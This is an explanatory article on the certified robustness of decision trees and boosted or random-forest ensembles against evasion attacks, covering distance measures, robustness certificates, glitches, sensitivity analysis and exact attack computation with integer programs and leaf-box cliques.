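# Certified robustness of decision trees against evasion attacks, and randomized smoothing of tree models

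## What are decision trees, evasion attacks and robustness certificates?

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies a record through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. In an evasion attack, someone deliberately alters the record before the model processes it to try to change the model's answer. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a given input, no alteration up to a stated size can change that answer.

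### Trees, stumps and ensembles

Suppose a lender sorts loan applications by two features, yearly income in thousands of pounds and number of missed payments. A small decision tree might first test whether income is at most 30. If so, the answer is "reject". If income is higher, a second test checks whether the applicant has missed at most 2 payments, and the answer is "approve" if yes and "reject" if no. Each test is at a node, the first node is the root, and the end points that hold the answers are the leaves.

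The leaf box of a leaf is the set of inputs that reach it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, describe a box by one interval per feature and build it from the root down. The root's box is the whole space, because every input starts there. Each test then cuts the interval of one feature in two and leaves the other features alone. The lender's tree has three boxes:

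- income up to 30, any number of missed payments: reject
- income above 30, at most 2 missed payments: approve
- income above 30, more than 2 missed payments: reject

The boxes never overlap, and together they cover every possible record. A tree is therefore a step function that is constant inside each box and jumps only at the borders. If a path tests the same feature twice, the box keeps only the values that pass both tests, so "above 30" followed by "at most 50" leaves the interval from 30 to 50. A test on a binary feature (0 or 1) fixes its value, and a feature that the path never tests can take any value.

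All this assumes that each test uses a single feature. Oblique trees combine several features in one test, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, note that ensembles seldom use them, partly because they take more work to build.

A stump is a tree with one split. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, define it by a feature j, a split position v and two leaf values between 0 and 1. It outputs the left value if feature j is at most v, and the right value otherwise. One stump is a crude classifier, but many combined can be useful in practice. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, note that AdaBoost, an early and influential learning algorithm, used stumps, as did some real-time face detectors.

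An ensemble is a set of trees or stumps whose outputs are added up or put to a vote. In a random forest, each tree is trained on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, so that the trees make different mistakes and their combined answer is steadier than any single tree's. In boosting, trees are trained one after another, each to correct the errors of the ensemble so far. In one common version, described by Andriushchenko and Hein, each training example has weight exp(−y·F(x)) when the next tree is trained, where y is the true label, +1 or −1, and F(x) is the ensemble's current total output, whose sign is the predicted class. A misclassified example with y·F(x) = −1 gets weight 2.72, and a correctly classified one with y·F(x) = 1 gets 0.37, so the errors have the most influence on the new tree.

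In an ensemble, an input lands in one leaf of every tree, and the output depends on the combination of leaves. Ten trees with eight leaves each allow up to 8^10 combinations, about 1.07 billion, although many of these are impossible because no input can satisfy the conditions for all ten leaves. Much of the difficulty in proving anything about ensembles comes from how quickly the number of combinations grows as trees are added.

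### Where these models are in use

Decision trees suit tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. Such tables mix numbers with categories, put features on very different scales and have missing values. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmniTabBench* that neural networks need careful preprocessing to handle such data, while the popular boosted-tree programs XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost have built-in ways to handle categories and missing values. A single tree is also easy to inspect, since a person can read off the path behind any answer, but an ensemble of several hundred trees is harder to inspect.

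In finance, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that gradient boosting made up 32% of AI uses in a survey of 118 firms. Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, came second with 10%, followed closely by random forests and decision trees. A third of the firms used AI to detect fraud, though the survey's figures do not show how many of those fraud detectors are trees. In medicine, *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike et al., 2026) evaluates the first AI sepsis test authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration, a random forest that takes up to 22 patient measurements.

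Of the uses of decision trees, malware detection most obviously involves an adversary. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of 3.2 million files, each converted into a row of up to 2,568 numbers, and boosted-tree classifiers trained on them. The benchmark includes 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged at first.

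Trees are no longer the most accurate models on standard tabular benchmarks. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) reports that, after decades of dominance, boosted trees have been overtaken by tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained to predict on a new table immediately. The top two models on the TabArena leaderboard on November 20, 2026 were both of this type (Jia and Wang, 2026, *Tabra Blends*). However, *Beyond IID* (Purucker and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets and found tree-based models and conventional neural networks still ahead on very large tables, and on tasks where the test cases come from a hospital or country absent from the training data. Prior Labs' newer model has since narrowed those gaps. Jiang and colleagues ran untuned models on 3,030 datasets and found no overall winner. The robustness of trees is worth studying even where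 other models are more accurate, because trees are used where errors are costly and their box structure permits exact proofs that are out of reach for most large networks.

### Evasion attacks and the size of a change

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time to cause a wrong answer, without changing the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats this as a separate class from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. A loan applicant with an income above 30 and three missed payments carries out an evasion attack on the lender's tree by getting one of the missed payments removed from the file.

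Kantchelian and colleagues formally define the attacker's problem as finding, for a classifier c and an input x, the input x' closest to x for which c(x') differs from c(x). The distance between x and x' represents the attacker's effort. They put no limit on what the attacker knows because they want to measure the model's weakness, not a particular attacker's skill. The formal problem also covers changes made without malice. Andriushchenko and Hein include worst-case measurement error among the changes a robust model should withstand, and in a blood test such error is a more likely concern than an attack.

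The answer depends on how one measures distance, and four measures are standard. If an attacker turns a record with three features, (2, 5, 1), into (5, 1, 1), the features change by 3, 4 and 0.

| Distance | Rule | Value for this change | What the cheapest attack tends to look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of features changed | 2 | few features, each changed by any amount |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | few features, changed by modest amounts |
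| l2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 | small changes over more features |
| l-infinity | largest single change | 4 | the same small change spread over many features |

The radius r is the largest distance the attacker may move an input. An attacker with an l0 radius of 1 could not make the change in the table, but could set the first feature to a million. An attacker with an l-infinity radius of 4 could change all three features by 4 each, but could not set the first to a million. Every measure except l0 also depends on units, since a change of 1 is small for income in pounds but large for missed payments. Andriushchenko and Hein deal with this by scaling every feature to the range from 0 to 1.

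Flipping k binary features gives an l0 and l1 distance of k and an l2 distance of √k, so these three distances rank attacks identically. The l-infinity distance is 1 whether the attacker flips one feature or all of them, so it can't distinguish between attacks. Work on binary data therefore mostly uses l0, where the radius is the number of features the attacker may flip.

### Certificates, and why a failed attack is not one

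A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated radius alters the prediction. The certified radius of an input is the largest radius for which a given method can supply that proof. A better method may certify a larger radius for the same model and input.

A certificate doesn't show whether a prediction is correct. A tree can be wrong about an applicant and remain wrong under every permitted change. To score a model on a whole test set, researchers therefore use certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies at radius r. Suppose a model gets nine of ten test inputs right, with certified radii 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and gets the tenth wrong with a certified radius of 4. Its certified accuracy is 90% at radius 0, 70% at radius 1, 40% at radius 2 and 20% at radius 3. At radius 4 it is zero, because the only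 input certified at that radius is misclassified. Chen and colleagues report a figure of this type, which they call verified accuracy, of 78% for an ensemble of 200 boosted trees on images of handwritten digits when every pixel may change by up to 0.2.

A verifier is a program that issues certificates. It is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction a permitted change could alter, and complete if it certifies every input whose prediction no permitted change can alter. Soundness is essential because a false certificate is worse than none, but it is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) draw the same distinction in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, where any certificate is a sufficient condition for robustness and an exact certificate is also a necessary one.

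Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed. One check that Andriushchenko and Hein use for boosted trees finds the worst output of each tree separately and adds these up. If the total still favours the original class, the input is safe, because the trees' combined output can never be worse than this sum. But the check can fail to certify a safe input. For example, suppose two trees test the same feature, and a positive total means "approve". The first outputs +3 if the feature is at most 6 and −1 otherwise, and the second outputs −1 if the feature is at most 4 and +3 otherwise. The input has the value 5, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. Each tree's worst output is −1, so the check computes a total of −2 and does not certify the input. However, no value is both above 6 and at most 4, so the actual total never drops below 2 and the input is safe.

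Failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because, as Lee and colleagues argue, another technique might succeed where the first one failed. Trees are a clear example. Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input moves the output fastest. A tree's output is constant inside each box, so the gradient there is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Such an attack would fail even against an extremely fragile tree.

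Blind trial and error does little better. For a record with 1,024 binary features, the size Lee and colleagues use to describe molecules, about 179 million records lie within an l0 radius of 3. An attack that tries a million of them leaves more than 99% untested. A failed attack proves robustness when the search provably covers every case. Some slower search algorithms for trees do this, which makes them verifiers.

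A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful change, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds at distance 4 and a sound verifier certifies radius 1.5, the smallest harmful change lies between 1.5 and 4. Attacks and certificates also bound a model's robustness on a test set. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly. Of those 900, an attack within radius r breaks 200, and a verifier certifies 550 at the same radius. The true share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust is then between 55% and 70%. The other 150 correctly classified inputs are undecided, and a stronger attack or a better verifier could reduce that number.

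So far we have considered an ordinary tree or ensemble, evaluated once on the original input. Randomized smoothing uses such a model, called the base classifier, to build a new one, called the smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the answer that the base classifier is most likely to give when the input is randomly perturbed. Its robustness certificate depends on how much the random perturbations of two nearby inputs overlap, and covers only the smoothed classifier's answers, not the base classifier's.

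## Why can one small change flip a decision tree's answer?

A decision tree's output jumps at the edges of its leaf boxes, so the lender's tree rejects an applicant with an income of 30 but approves one with an income of 30.1 and no missed payments. The second applicant would get the same output with an income of 300, so the output doesn't show that they are close to a border. Many trees store a score in each leaf, such as the share of good payers among the training records that ended there, but that score is also constant across the box.

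Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between answers, and it isn't always a fault when a small change across that boundary flips the answer. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, give the example of a university that accepts only students above a cut-off grade. Two students with almost the same grade will get different decisions if the cut-off falls between them. Trees are brittle because many inputs can lie close to a boundary, and because one feature can override all the others.

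Changing one feature can flip a decision tree's answer because the result of each test determines which tests come next. If the change alters the result of a test near the root, the input follows a different branch, where the remaining tests may use different features. The values that produced the old answer may then have no influence on the new one. In a linear model, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, changing one feature alters only one term.

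Paths are also short. To move an input into a leaf's box, an attacker only has to change features tested on the path to that leaf. If a leaf four tests below the root gives the opposite answer, changing at most four features is enough to reach it, even if the input has thousands.

### Training ignores the distance to the threshold

The usual training procedure chooses a split by trying many features and thresholds and keeping the split that separates the classes most cleanly. A common measure of how mixed a group is is Gini impurity, which equals 2p(1 − p) for a group with a share p of one class and 1 − p of the other. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix. For each possible split, the procedure averages the impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by size, and it picks the split with the lowest average.

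Suppose a lender has records of five borrowers who defaulted and five who paid reliably. Each record has two features on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lender must choose which feature to split at 0.5.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.48, 0.49 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 |
| Good payers | 0.51, 0.52, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Average impurity after the split | 0 | 0.17 |
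| Correct with no attack | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct if an attacker can move each value by 0.03 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Training picks feature A because its split is pure. But four of the ten people are within 0.02 of the threshold, so a tiny change can move any of them to the wrong side. A different threshold wouldn't help much, since every threshold that keeps the groups pure lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Feature B misplaces one defaulter, but every value is at least 0.25 from its threshold, so an attacker making such small changes can't move anyone across it.

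Impurity and the training loss that boosted trees reduce both depend only on which side of the threshold each record falls, not on how far away it is. Some training methods take this distance into account, but the standard ones don't. Ignoring distance tends to cause more trouble further down the tree, where a group may contain only a handful of records and training may still draw a narrow box around one of them to make the groups purer.

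### A tree with five binary features

The following tree is small enough to check by hand, and later sections use it again. The root tests x1.

- If x1 = 0, the tree tests x5 and outputs its value.
- If x1 = 1, the tree tests x2. If x2 = 0, it outputs 1.
- If x2 = 1, it tests x3. If x3 = 0, it outputs 1.
- If x3 = 1, it tests x4 and outputs its value.

The tree outputs 1 on the input (1,1,1,1,1). Flipping x4 changes the answer to 0, and no other single flip does. Flipping x1 leads to the test of x5, which also gives 1. Flipping x2 or x3 ends the path early at a leaf with the answer 1. Flipping x5 has no effect because the original path never tests it.

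Five binary features allow 32 inputs. Only four of them keep their answer under every single flip.

| Leaf box | Answer | Inputs | Inputs that survive every single flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x5 = 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| x1 = 0, x5 = 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

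When x1 = 0, the output is x5, so flipping x5 changes it. That rules out 16 inputs. When x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, the output is x4, so flipping x4 changes it, which rules out four more. The remaining 12 inputs all give the answer 1. Flipping x1 makes their output equal to x5, so only the six with x5 = 1 keep their answer. Two of those six can still be changed to 0 by a single flip that makes the first three features all 1 while x4 = 0. Flipping x2 does this to (1,0,1,0,1), and flipping x3 does it to (1,1,0,0,1). No single flip changes the answer for the other four, which are (1,0,0,0,1), (1,0,0,1,1), (1,0,1,1,1) and (1,1,0,1,1). Two flips can change even these, because setting both x1 and x5 to 0 always gives the answer 0.

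Some features affect the answer on more inputs than others. Flipping x1 changes the answer on 16 of the 32 inputs, and so does flipping x5, which decides the answer for every input on the left branch. Flipping x2, x3 or x4 changes the answer on only four inputs each. But flipping a feature deep in the tree can still change the answer for a particular input, as flipping x4 does for (1,1,1,1,1).

### Does averaging many trees help?

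Combining many trees helps to some extent. Suppose 100 trees vote on an application and 70 approve it. To reverse the decision, an attacker must change at least 21 votes, and changing a feature that only ten trees test can't do that. An ensemble has many more borders than a single tree, because its total can change wherever any one tree's output changes, but most of the jumps are smaller.

The protection is weaker when the trees resemble each other. Trees trained on overlapping data often test the same informative features at similar thresholds, so one change can cross dozens of thresholds at once. In boosting, one tree can also outweigh the others, because each leaf can hold a value of any size. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* with an invented two-tree model that recommends television shows from three features,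 each between 0 and 30. On the input (6, 4, 14), the trees output 0.1 and 10. Raising the first feature from 6 to 8 changes the second tree's output to −10, so the total falls from 10.1 to −9.9. With the usual conversion to probabilities, the predicted probability of a "yes" falls from above 99.99% to below 0.01%.

### Glitches

Sometimes increasing one feature slightly flips the answer, and increasing it a little more flips it back. Chandra and colleagues call this a glitch. They define it as three inputs that differ only in one feature, ordered by that feature's value, where the output rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The glitch's magnitude is the smaller of the two changes in output divided by the distance between the first and third inputs. Suppose an admissions model rejects an applicant with a grade of 8.6 (output 0), but would accept the same applicant with 8.65 (output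 1) and reject them with 8.7 (output 0). Both changes in output are 1, and the first and third grades are 0.1 apart, so the magnitude is 10. An ordinary cut-off is not a glitch, because the output changes only once.

A glitch requires two thresholds on the same feature. One tree can contain both, although the paper states that they must be in different trees. If the lender's tree rejected incomes up to 30 and, further down, incomes above 31, it could approve only applicants with incomes between 30 and 31. A single tree that tests each feature at most once, like the five-feature tree, can't have a glitch, but an ensemble of such trees can, because one tree's output may rise at 30 and another's may fall at 31.

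Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even when the trees are only of depth 4. Anyone can check a proposed glitch quickly, but no known method of finding one is fast on every ensemble. Chandra and colleagues nevertheless found glitches in all 15 boosted ensembles they searched, which ranged from 4 to 1,000 trees. Ten of these models form five pairs, each with one model trained conventionally and one trained for robustness on the same data. Robust training reduced the number of features with a glitch from 3 to 1 out of 8 on breast-cancer data and from 8 to 6 out of 8 on diabetes data. On IJCNN, a standard benchmark with 22 features, 12 features had a glitch with either kind of training. In the other two pairs, the models use different numbers of features, so their counts are harder to compare.

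Their most striking example comes from a separate breast-cancer model. As a measure of dents in the cells' outlines rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the predicted probability of cancer falls from 80% to 29% and then rises to 71%. Three oncologists confirmed that this makes no medical sense. However, no patient could have this record, because it sets the standard error of the cell radius to −0.6, and a standard error can't be negative.

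Chandra and colleagues also examined how much brittleness comes from the data. They took 2,200 test inputs for the robustly trained IJCNN model and found 258 whose answer could flip within a distance of 0.004. In 35 of these cases, training records of both classes lay within that distance, so a nearby border was to be expected. In 137 cases, the neighbouring training records all had the same label and gave no support for a border there. The other 86 had too few neighbours to judge. By contrast, 389 of 392 flips for a robustly trained diabetes model were in places where the classes overlap. The same search found 34 glitches for the IJCNN model and 23 for the diabetes model, so most fragile inputs are near an ordinary border. The paper suggests that glitches mostly arise where training data are scarce, but does not test this.

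### Sensitivity to a few features

An evasion attack starts from a given input, but we can also ask whether changing a feature could flip the answer for at least one possible input. Ahmad and colleagues call an ensemble sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features, by any amount, can get different answers. A stricter version also requires the model to be confident in both answers, with a predicted probability of at least 0.5 + p for one input and at most 0.5 − p for the other.

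They set p to 0.15, so the probability had to move from at least 65% to at most 35%, and checked features one at a time. A conventionally trained breast-cancer model of four trees was sensitive to 36% of its features, and a robustly trained one to 18%. An 80-tree model trained on RNA data was sensitive to all eight of its features. A 50-tree model of handwritten digits was sensitive to none of the ten pixels tested, which makes sense because one pixel carries little information about a digit. The models differ in their data as well as their size, so these figures don't show that adding trees increases sensitivity, but they do show that a model that sums 80 trees can still be sensitive.

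Checking a single tree for sensitivity takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the tree's size. For ensembles, Ahmad and colleagues proved the problem is NP-hard, even for one feature and trees of depth 3. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the result to stumps with a short argument based on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a given set add up to a target.

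Consider a subset-sum problem with the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11. Each number gets a stump that outputs the number if its binary feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. A fourth stump outputs −11.5 if its feature is 0 and −10.5 if it is 1. The sign of the total is the ensemble's answer. Flipping the fourth feature changes the sign only if the selected numbers add up to exactly 11. Selecting 3 and 8 gives 11, so the flip moves the total from −0.5 to 0.5. A fast test for sensitivity would therefore solve every subset-sum problem fast, and nobody knows how to do that. The hard part is searching for the other features' values. If the input were given, one could flip the fourth feature and check whether the answer changes.

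NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real models are often easier to check. Varshney and colleagues express the question as linear constraints, many of them on yes-or-no variables, and pass it to a commercial solver. They ran 1,290 single-feature checks on two-class models of up to 800 trees, and every check finished within an hour. The earlier program by Ahmad and colleagues timed out on 205 of them and was about five times slower on average.

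A pair of inputs that proves sensitivity may look nothing like a real record. In a model trained on Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, an unrestricted search found that changing age from 66 to 86 flips the answer for a person listed as never having worked and as working 92 hours a week in transport. Varshney and colleagues therefore steer the search towards common feature values and exclude regions that contain no data. This reduced the average distance between the pairs and the nearest real data from 0.57 to 0.17. For the same model, the new search found a 46-year-old executive with a doctorate for whom changing the age to 33 flips the answer. That pair is much closer to a real record, although the person is listed as both "Husband" and "Female". The method is mostly based on how common each value is separately, so it can fail to exclude combinations that don't make sense.

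A yes-or-no test also doesn't show how sensitive a tree is to each feature. The five-feature tree is sensitive to all five, but x1 affects 16 inputs and x4 only four. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead count the sensitive regions of the input space. An ensemble's thresholds divide this space into regions where the output is constant. A region is sensitive if changing only the chosen features, and crossing at most a set number of thresholds, can change the output by more than a set gap. In their small example, two features with two thresholds each give 3 × 3 = 9 regions, and the gap is 80. Two of the regions are sensitive to the first feature, because crossing the one threshold between them changes the output from −15 to 70.

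Counting is harder than finding one pair. The program XCount estimates the count to within 10% of the true value with at least 90% probability. It solved 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the next best program. However, it solved fewer than half of the cases with more than 400 thresholds. The count gives every region the same weight, regardless of how many real people fall in it.

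Naik and colleagues used these counts to test whether overfitting makes trees more sensitive. They trained ensembles of 20 to 40 shallow trees on the Adult data with increasing regularization, a training penalty that discourages unhelpful splits. Stronger regularization generally led to fewer sensitive regions and had almost no effect on accuracy. At least in these small models, some of the sensitivity came from splits that added little or no accuracy.

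## How is the worst attack on an ordinary tree or forest found?

The worst attack on an input is the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. For a single tree, an algorithm can find it exactly and very quickly. For an ensemble this is NP-complete, so the usual choice is between an exact search that may take an hour per input, a quick attack that may be larger than necessary, and a quick proof that may certify a smaller radius than the true one.

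### One tree

To change a tree's answer, an attacker must move the input into the box of a leaf with a different answer. The search measures the distance to each of these boxes and keeps the smallest. To find the nearest point in a box, it keeps each feature value that is already inside the box's interval for that feature and moves every other value to the nearer end of its interval. According to *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), this gives the nearest point under every distance from l0 to l-infinity, so the choice of distance only affects which box is nearest.

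Suppose a tree has two features, u and v, each between 0 and 10. The root tests whether u is at most 6. If u is above 6, the tree outputs 1. Otherwise, it tests whether v is at most 4, and outputs 0 if it is. If v is above 4, the tree tests whether u is at most 3, and outputs 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't. The tree outputs 0 for the input u = 2, v = 3, and outputs 1 in two boxes.

| Box with answer 1 | Change needed | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
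|---|---|---|---|---|
| u above 6 | u from 2 to 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| u above 3 and at most 6, v above 4 | u from 2 to 3, v from 3 to 4 | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |

The worst attack is a large change to u alone under l0, and a small change to both features under l2 and l-infinity. The attacker has to go slightly past each threshold, so these distances are limits that an attack can get arbitrarily close to.

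The same search works on the five-feature tree, where it compares the input with the two boxes that have the answer 0 instead of checking all 32 possible inputs. From the input (1,1,1,1,1), reaching the box with x1 = x5 = 0 takes two flips, and reaching the box with x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 and x4 = 0 takes one, so the worst attack flips x4. From (1,0,0,0,1), both boxes are two flips away, so no single flip changes the answer.

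Building every box in full takes time proportional to n × d for a tree with n nodes and d features. Chen and colleagues give a faster version for the l-infinity distance. It updates the distance during a single walk through the tree, so it takes time proportional to n.

### Why an ensemble is harder

Every tree in an ensemble receives the same changed input, so the attacker can't choose the most damaging leaf in each tree separately. One example is an ensemble of three stumps that adds up their outputs and answers 1 when the total is positive.

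| Stump | First leaf | Second leaf |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1: −2 if u is at most 6 | A2: +3 if u is above 6 |
| B | B1: +3 if u is at most 4 | B2: −2 if u is above 4 |
| C | C1: −2 if v is at most 8 | C2: +3 if v is above 8 |

The input u = 5, v = 5 lands in A1, B2 and C1, so the total is −6 and the answer is 0. Raising u above 6 or lowering it to 4 adds 5 to the total, but the attacker can't do both. Either change leaves the total at −1, so the attacker must also raise v above 8, which brings the total to 4. The smallest successful attack therefore moves u by 1 and v by 3. Its l0 distance is 2, its l2 distance is √10 ≈ 3.16 and its l-infinity distance is 3.

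Three stumps have only eight combinations of leaves, and two of these are impossible because they contain both A2 and B1. Hundreds of deep trees have too many combinations to list. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold.

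Each clause becomes a tree with a single bad leaf, which an input reaches only if all three of the clause's conditions fail. If there are 13 clauses, the bad leaf has the value −13 and every other leaf has the value 1. An input that satisfies every clause gets a total of 13. If it fails even one clause, the total is at most −13 + 12 = −1. Finding an input with a positive total is therefore the same as solving 3-SAT. The proof doesn't use distance, so it can be hard to find any input with the other answer, let alone the nearest one.

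### The exact solution as an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues nevertheless compute the exact minimum by writing the attack as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimizes, under linear constraints, a weighted sum of variables, some of which must be 0 or 1. General-purpose solvers for these problems set some variables, calculate the best result still possible, and discard groups of settings that cannot beat the best solution so far.

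Each distinct test in the ensemble gets a variable that is 1 if the changed input passes the test. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the changed input lands there. Three kinds of constraint connect them:

- Tests of the same feature must agree. An input with u at most 4 also has u at most 6, so the variable for the first test can't exceed the variable for the second.
- Exactly one leaf variable in each tree is 1, and it must match the results of the tests on its path.
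- The leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf variable, must add up to a total that gives the other answer.

In the three-stump example, let p1, p2 and p3 stand for the tests "u at most 4", "u at most 6" and "v at most 8". The original input has p1 = 0, p2 = 1 and p3 = 1. The l0 distance is p1 + (1 − p2) + (1 − p3), and the squared l2 distance is p1 + (1 − p2) + 9(1 − p3), because v must change by 3 to reach its threshold. The solver finds minimums of 2 and 10, which match the attack above. Without the constraint p1 ≤ p2, it would return p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, which requires u to be both at most 4 and above 6, and would give a squared distance of only 2. For the l-infinity distance, the solver minimizes an extra variable that must be at least as large as the change to every feature.

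The formulation can penalize changes to some features more than others, or require that exactly one of several binary features be 1, for example when they encode a category. The program's size grows in proportion to the model's, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially.

One shortcut is to let the variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program solvable in polynomial time. This gives the attacker extra options, so the result never exceeds the true minimum and is a valid certificate, but it can be very loose. In the example, the minimum squared distance falls from 10 to 2.8, so the certified l2 radius is 1.67 when the true one is 3.16. Chen and colleagues tried the shortcut on boosted models for nine datasets. On breast-cancer data, it certified an average l-infinity radius of 0.064, against a true minimum of 0.210. On MNIST, a standard set of images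 of handwritten digits, it certified 0.003 against 0.011 and took 332 seconds per image, almost as long as the exact solver's 367.

Kantchelian and colleagues used the exact solver to compare trees with other classifiers. They trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked each on the same 100 test images, which all seven classified correctly. The boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees misclassified 0.25% of the test set and the random forest of 80 trees misclassified 0.20%, close to the best of the other models. But these two were the easiest to fool under all four distances. The hardest to fool was a support vector machine, which classifies an image by its similarity to stored training images.

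This comparison is somewhat uneven because the solver found the true minimum change only for the trees, the two linear models and an ensemble of linear classifiers. For the neural network and the support vector machine, the study used approximate attacks, which may have missed smaller changes. The evidence that trees are more fragile than linear models is therefore firmer than the evidence that they are more fragile than neural networks.

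### Boxes as a graph

Another approach is to fix a radius and check whether any change within it alters the prediction. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that this yes-or-no check is potentially much easier than finding the smallest change that alters it. Repeating the check at different radii narrows down that minimum, because each result halves the range where it can lie. Chen and colleagues use ten such steps.

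The method answers the question for one radius by turning the ensemble into a graph. It first discards every leaf whose box the attacker can't reach. Each remaining leaf becomes a point in the graph, and a line joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so lines only join leaves from different trees. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. With K trees, a clique of K leaves has one leaf from each tree.

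Every such clique corresponds to a combination of leaves that some input within the radius can reach, because boxes that overlap in pairs all share a point. If several intervals on a line overlap in pairs, the highest of their lower ends is below the lowest of their upper ends, so they all share the stretch in between. The same argument applies to each feature of the boxes separately. It also covers the region within an l-infinity radius, which is a box. Other shapes don't always have this property, since three circles can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

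Take the three stumps with an l-infinity radius of 2, so that u and v can each be anything from 3 to 7. The leaf C2 is out of reach because it needs v above 8. All the other leaves of different stumps overlap except A2 and B1. That leaves three cliques:

- A1, B1, C1, with a total of −1
- A1, B2, C1, with a total of −6
- A2, B2, C1, with a total of −1

None is positive, so no change within radius 2 alters the answer.

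For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues show that this exact check takes min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)} time. The first term comes from choosing one leaf from each tree. The second comes from a theorem that m boxes in d dimensions form at most about (2m)^d cliques that can't be enlarged. With 100 trees of eight leaves and only two features, n^K is about 2 × 10^90, but (2Kn)^d is 1,600², or 2.56 million. A model with many trees but very few features can therefore be checked exactly. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, both terms are too large to be useful in practice.

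For larger models, a bound on the worst attack is computed instead of the exact answer. The crudest bound adds up each tree's worst output. In the example with radius 2, this gives 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, which can't rule out an attack. The multi-level method puts the trees in small groups and lists the cliques within each group. Merging A and B leaves three possible combinations, worth 1, −4 and 1. Adding C's −2 to the highest of these gives −1, which proves that the input is safe. The method can keep merging groups until it reaches the exact answer, or stop at any point with a valid but possibly loose bound.

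The region can cover only some of the features. Chen and colleagues also let a single pixel vary while the rest of the image stayed fixed, to see which pixels could change the prediction on their own.

### Why the choice of distance matters

The clique argument fails for distances such as l2, because the region within the radius is no longer a box. With an l2 radius of 3.1 in the example, the attacker can move u above 6 (a distance of 1) or v above 8 (a distance of 3). The boxes of A2 and C2 overlap, but moving into both takes a distance of 3.16, which is too far. Wang and colleagues fix this by computing the box that all the leaves in a group share and measuring the distance to it directly.

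They also found that how easy it is to check an ensemble of stumps depends on the distance. Under l-infinity, each feature has its own limit on how far it can change, so a program can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results. Under l0, the program calculates how much each feature could shift the total if the attacker set it freely, then picks the features with the largest shifts. In the example, u and v can each add 5 to the total of −6. Changing one gives −1 and changing both gives 4, so the exact l0 minimum is 2. Apart from reading the stumps, the program spends most of its time sorting the features.

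Exact verification of stump ensembles is NP-complete for every lp distance with p strictly between 0 and infinity, including l1 and l2. Wang and colleagues prove this using the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection from a set of items, each with a weight and a value, has total weight at most C and total value at least D.

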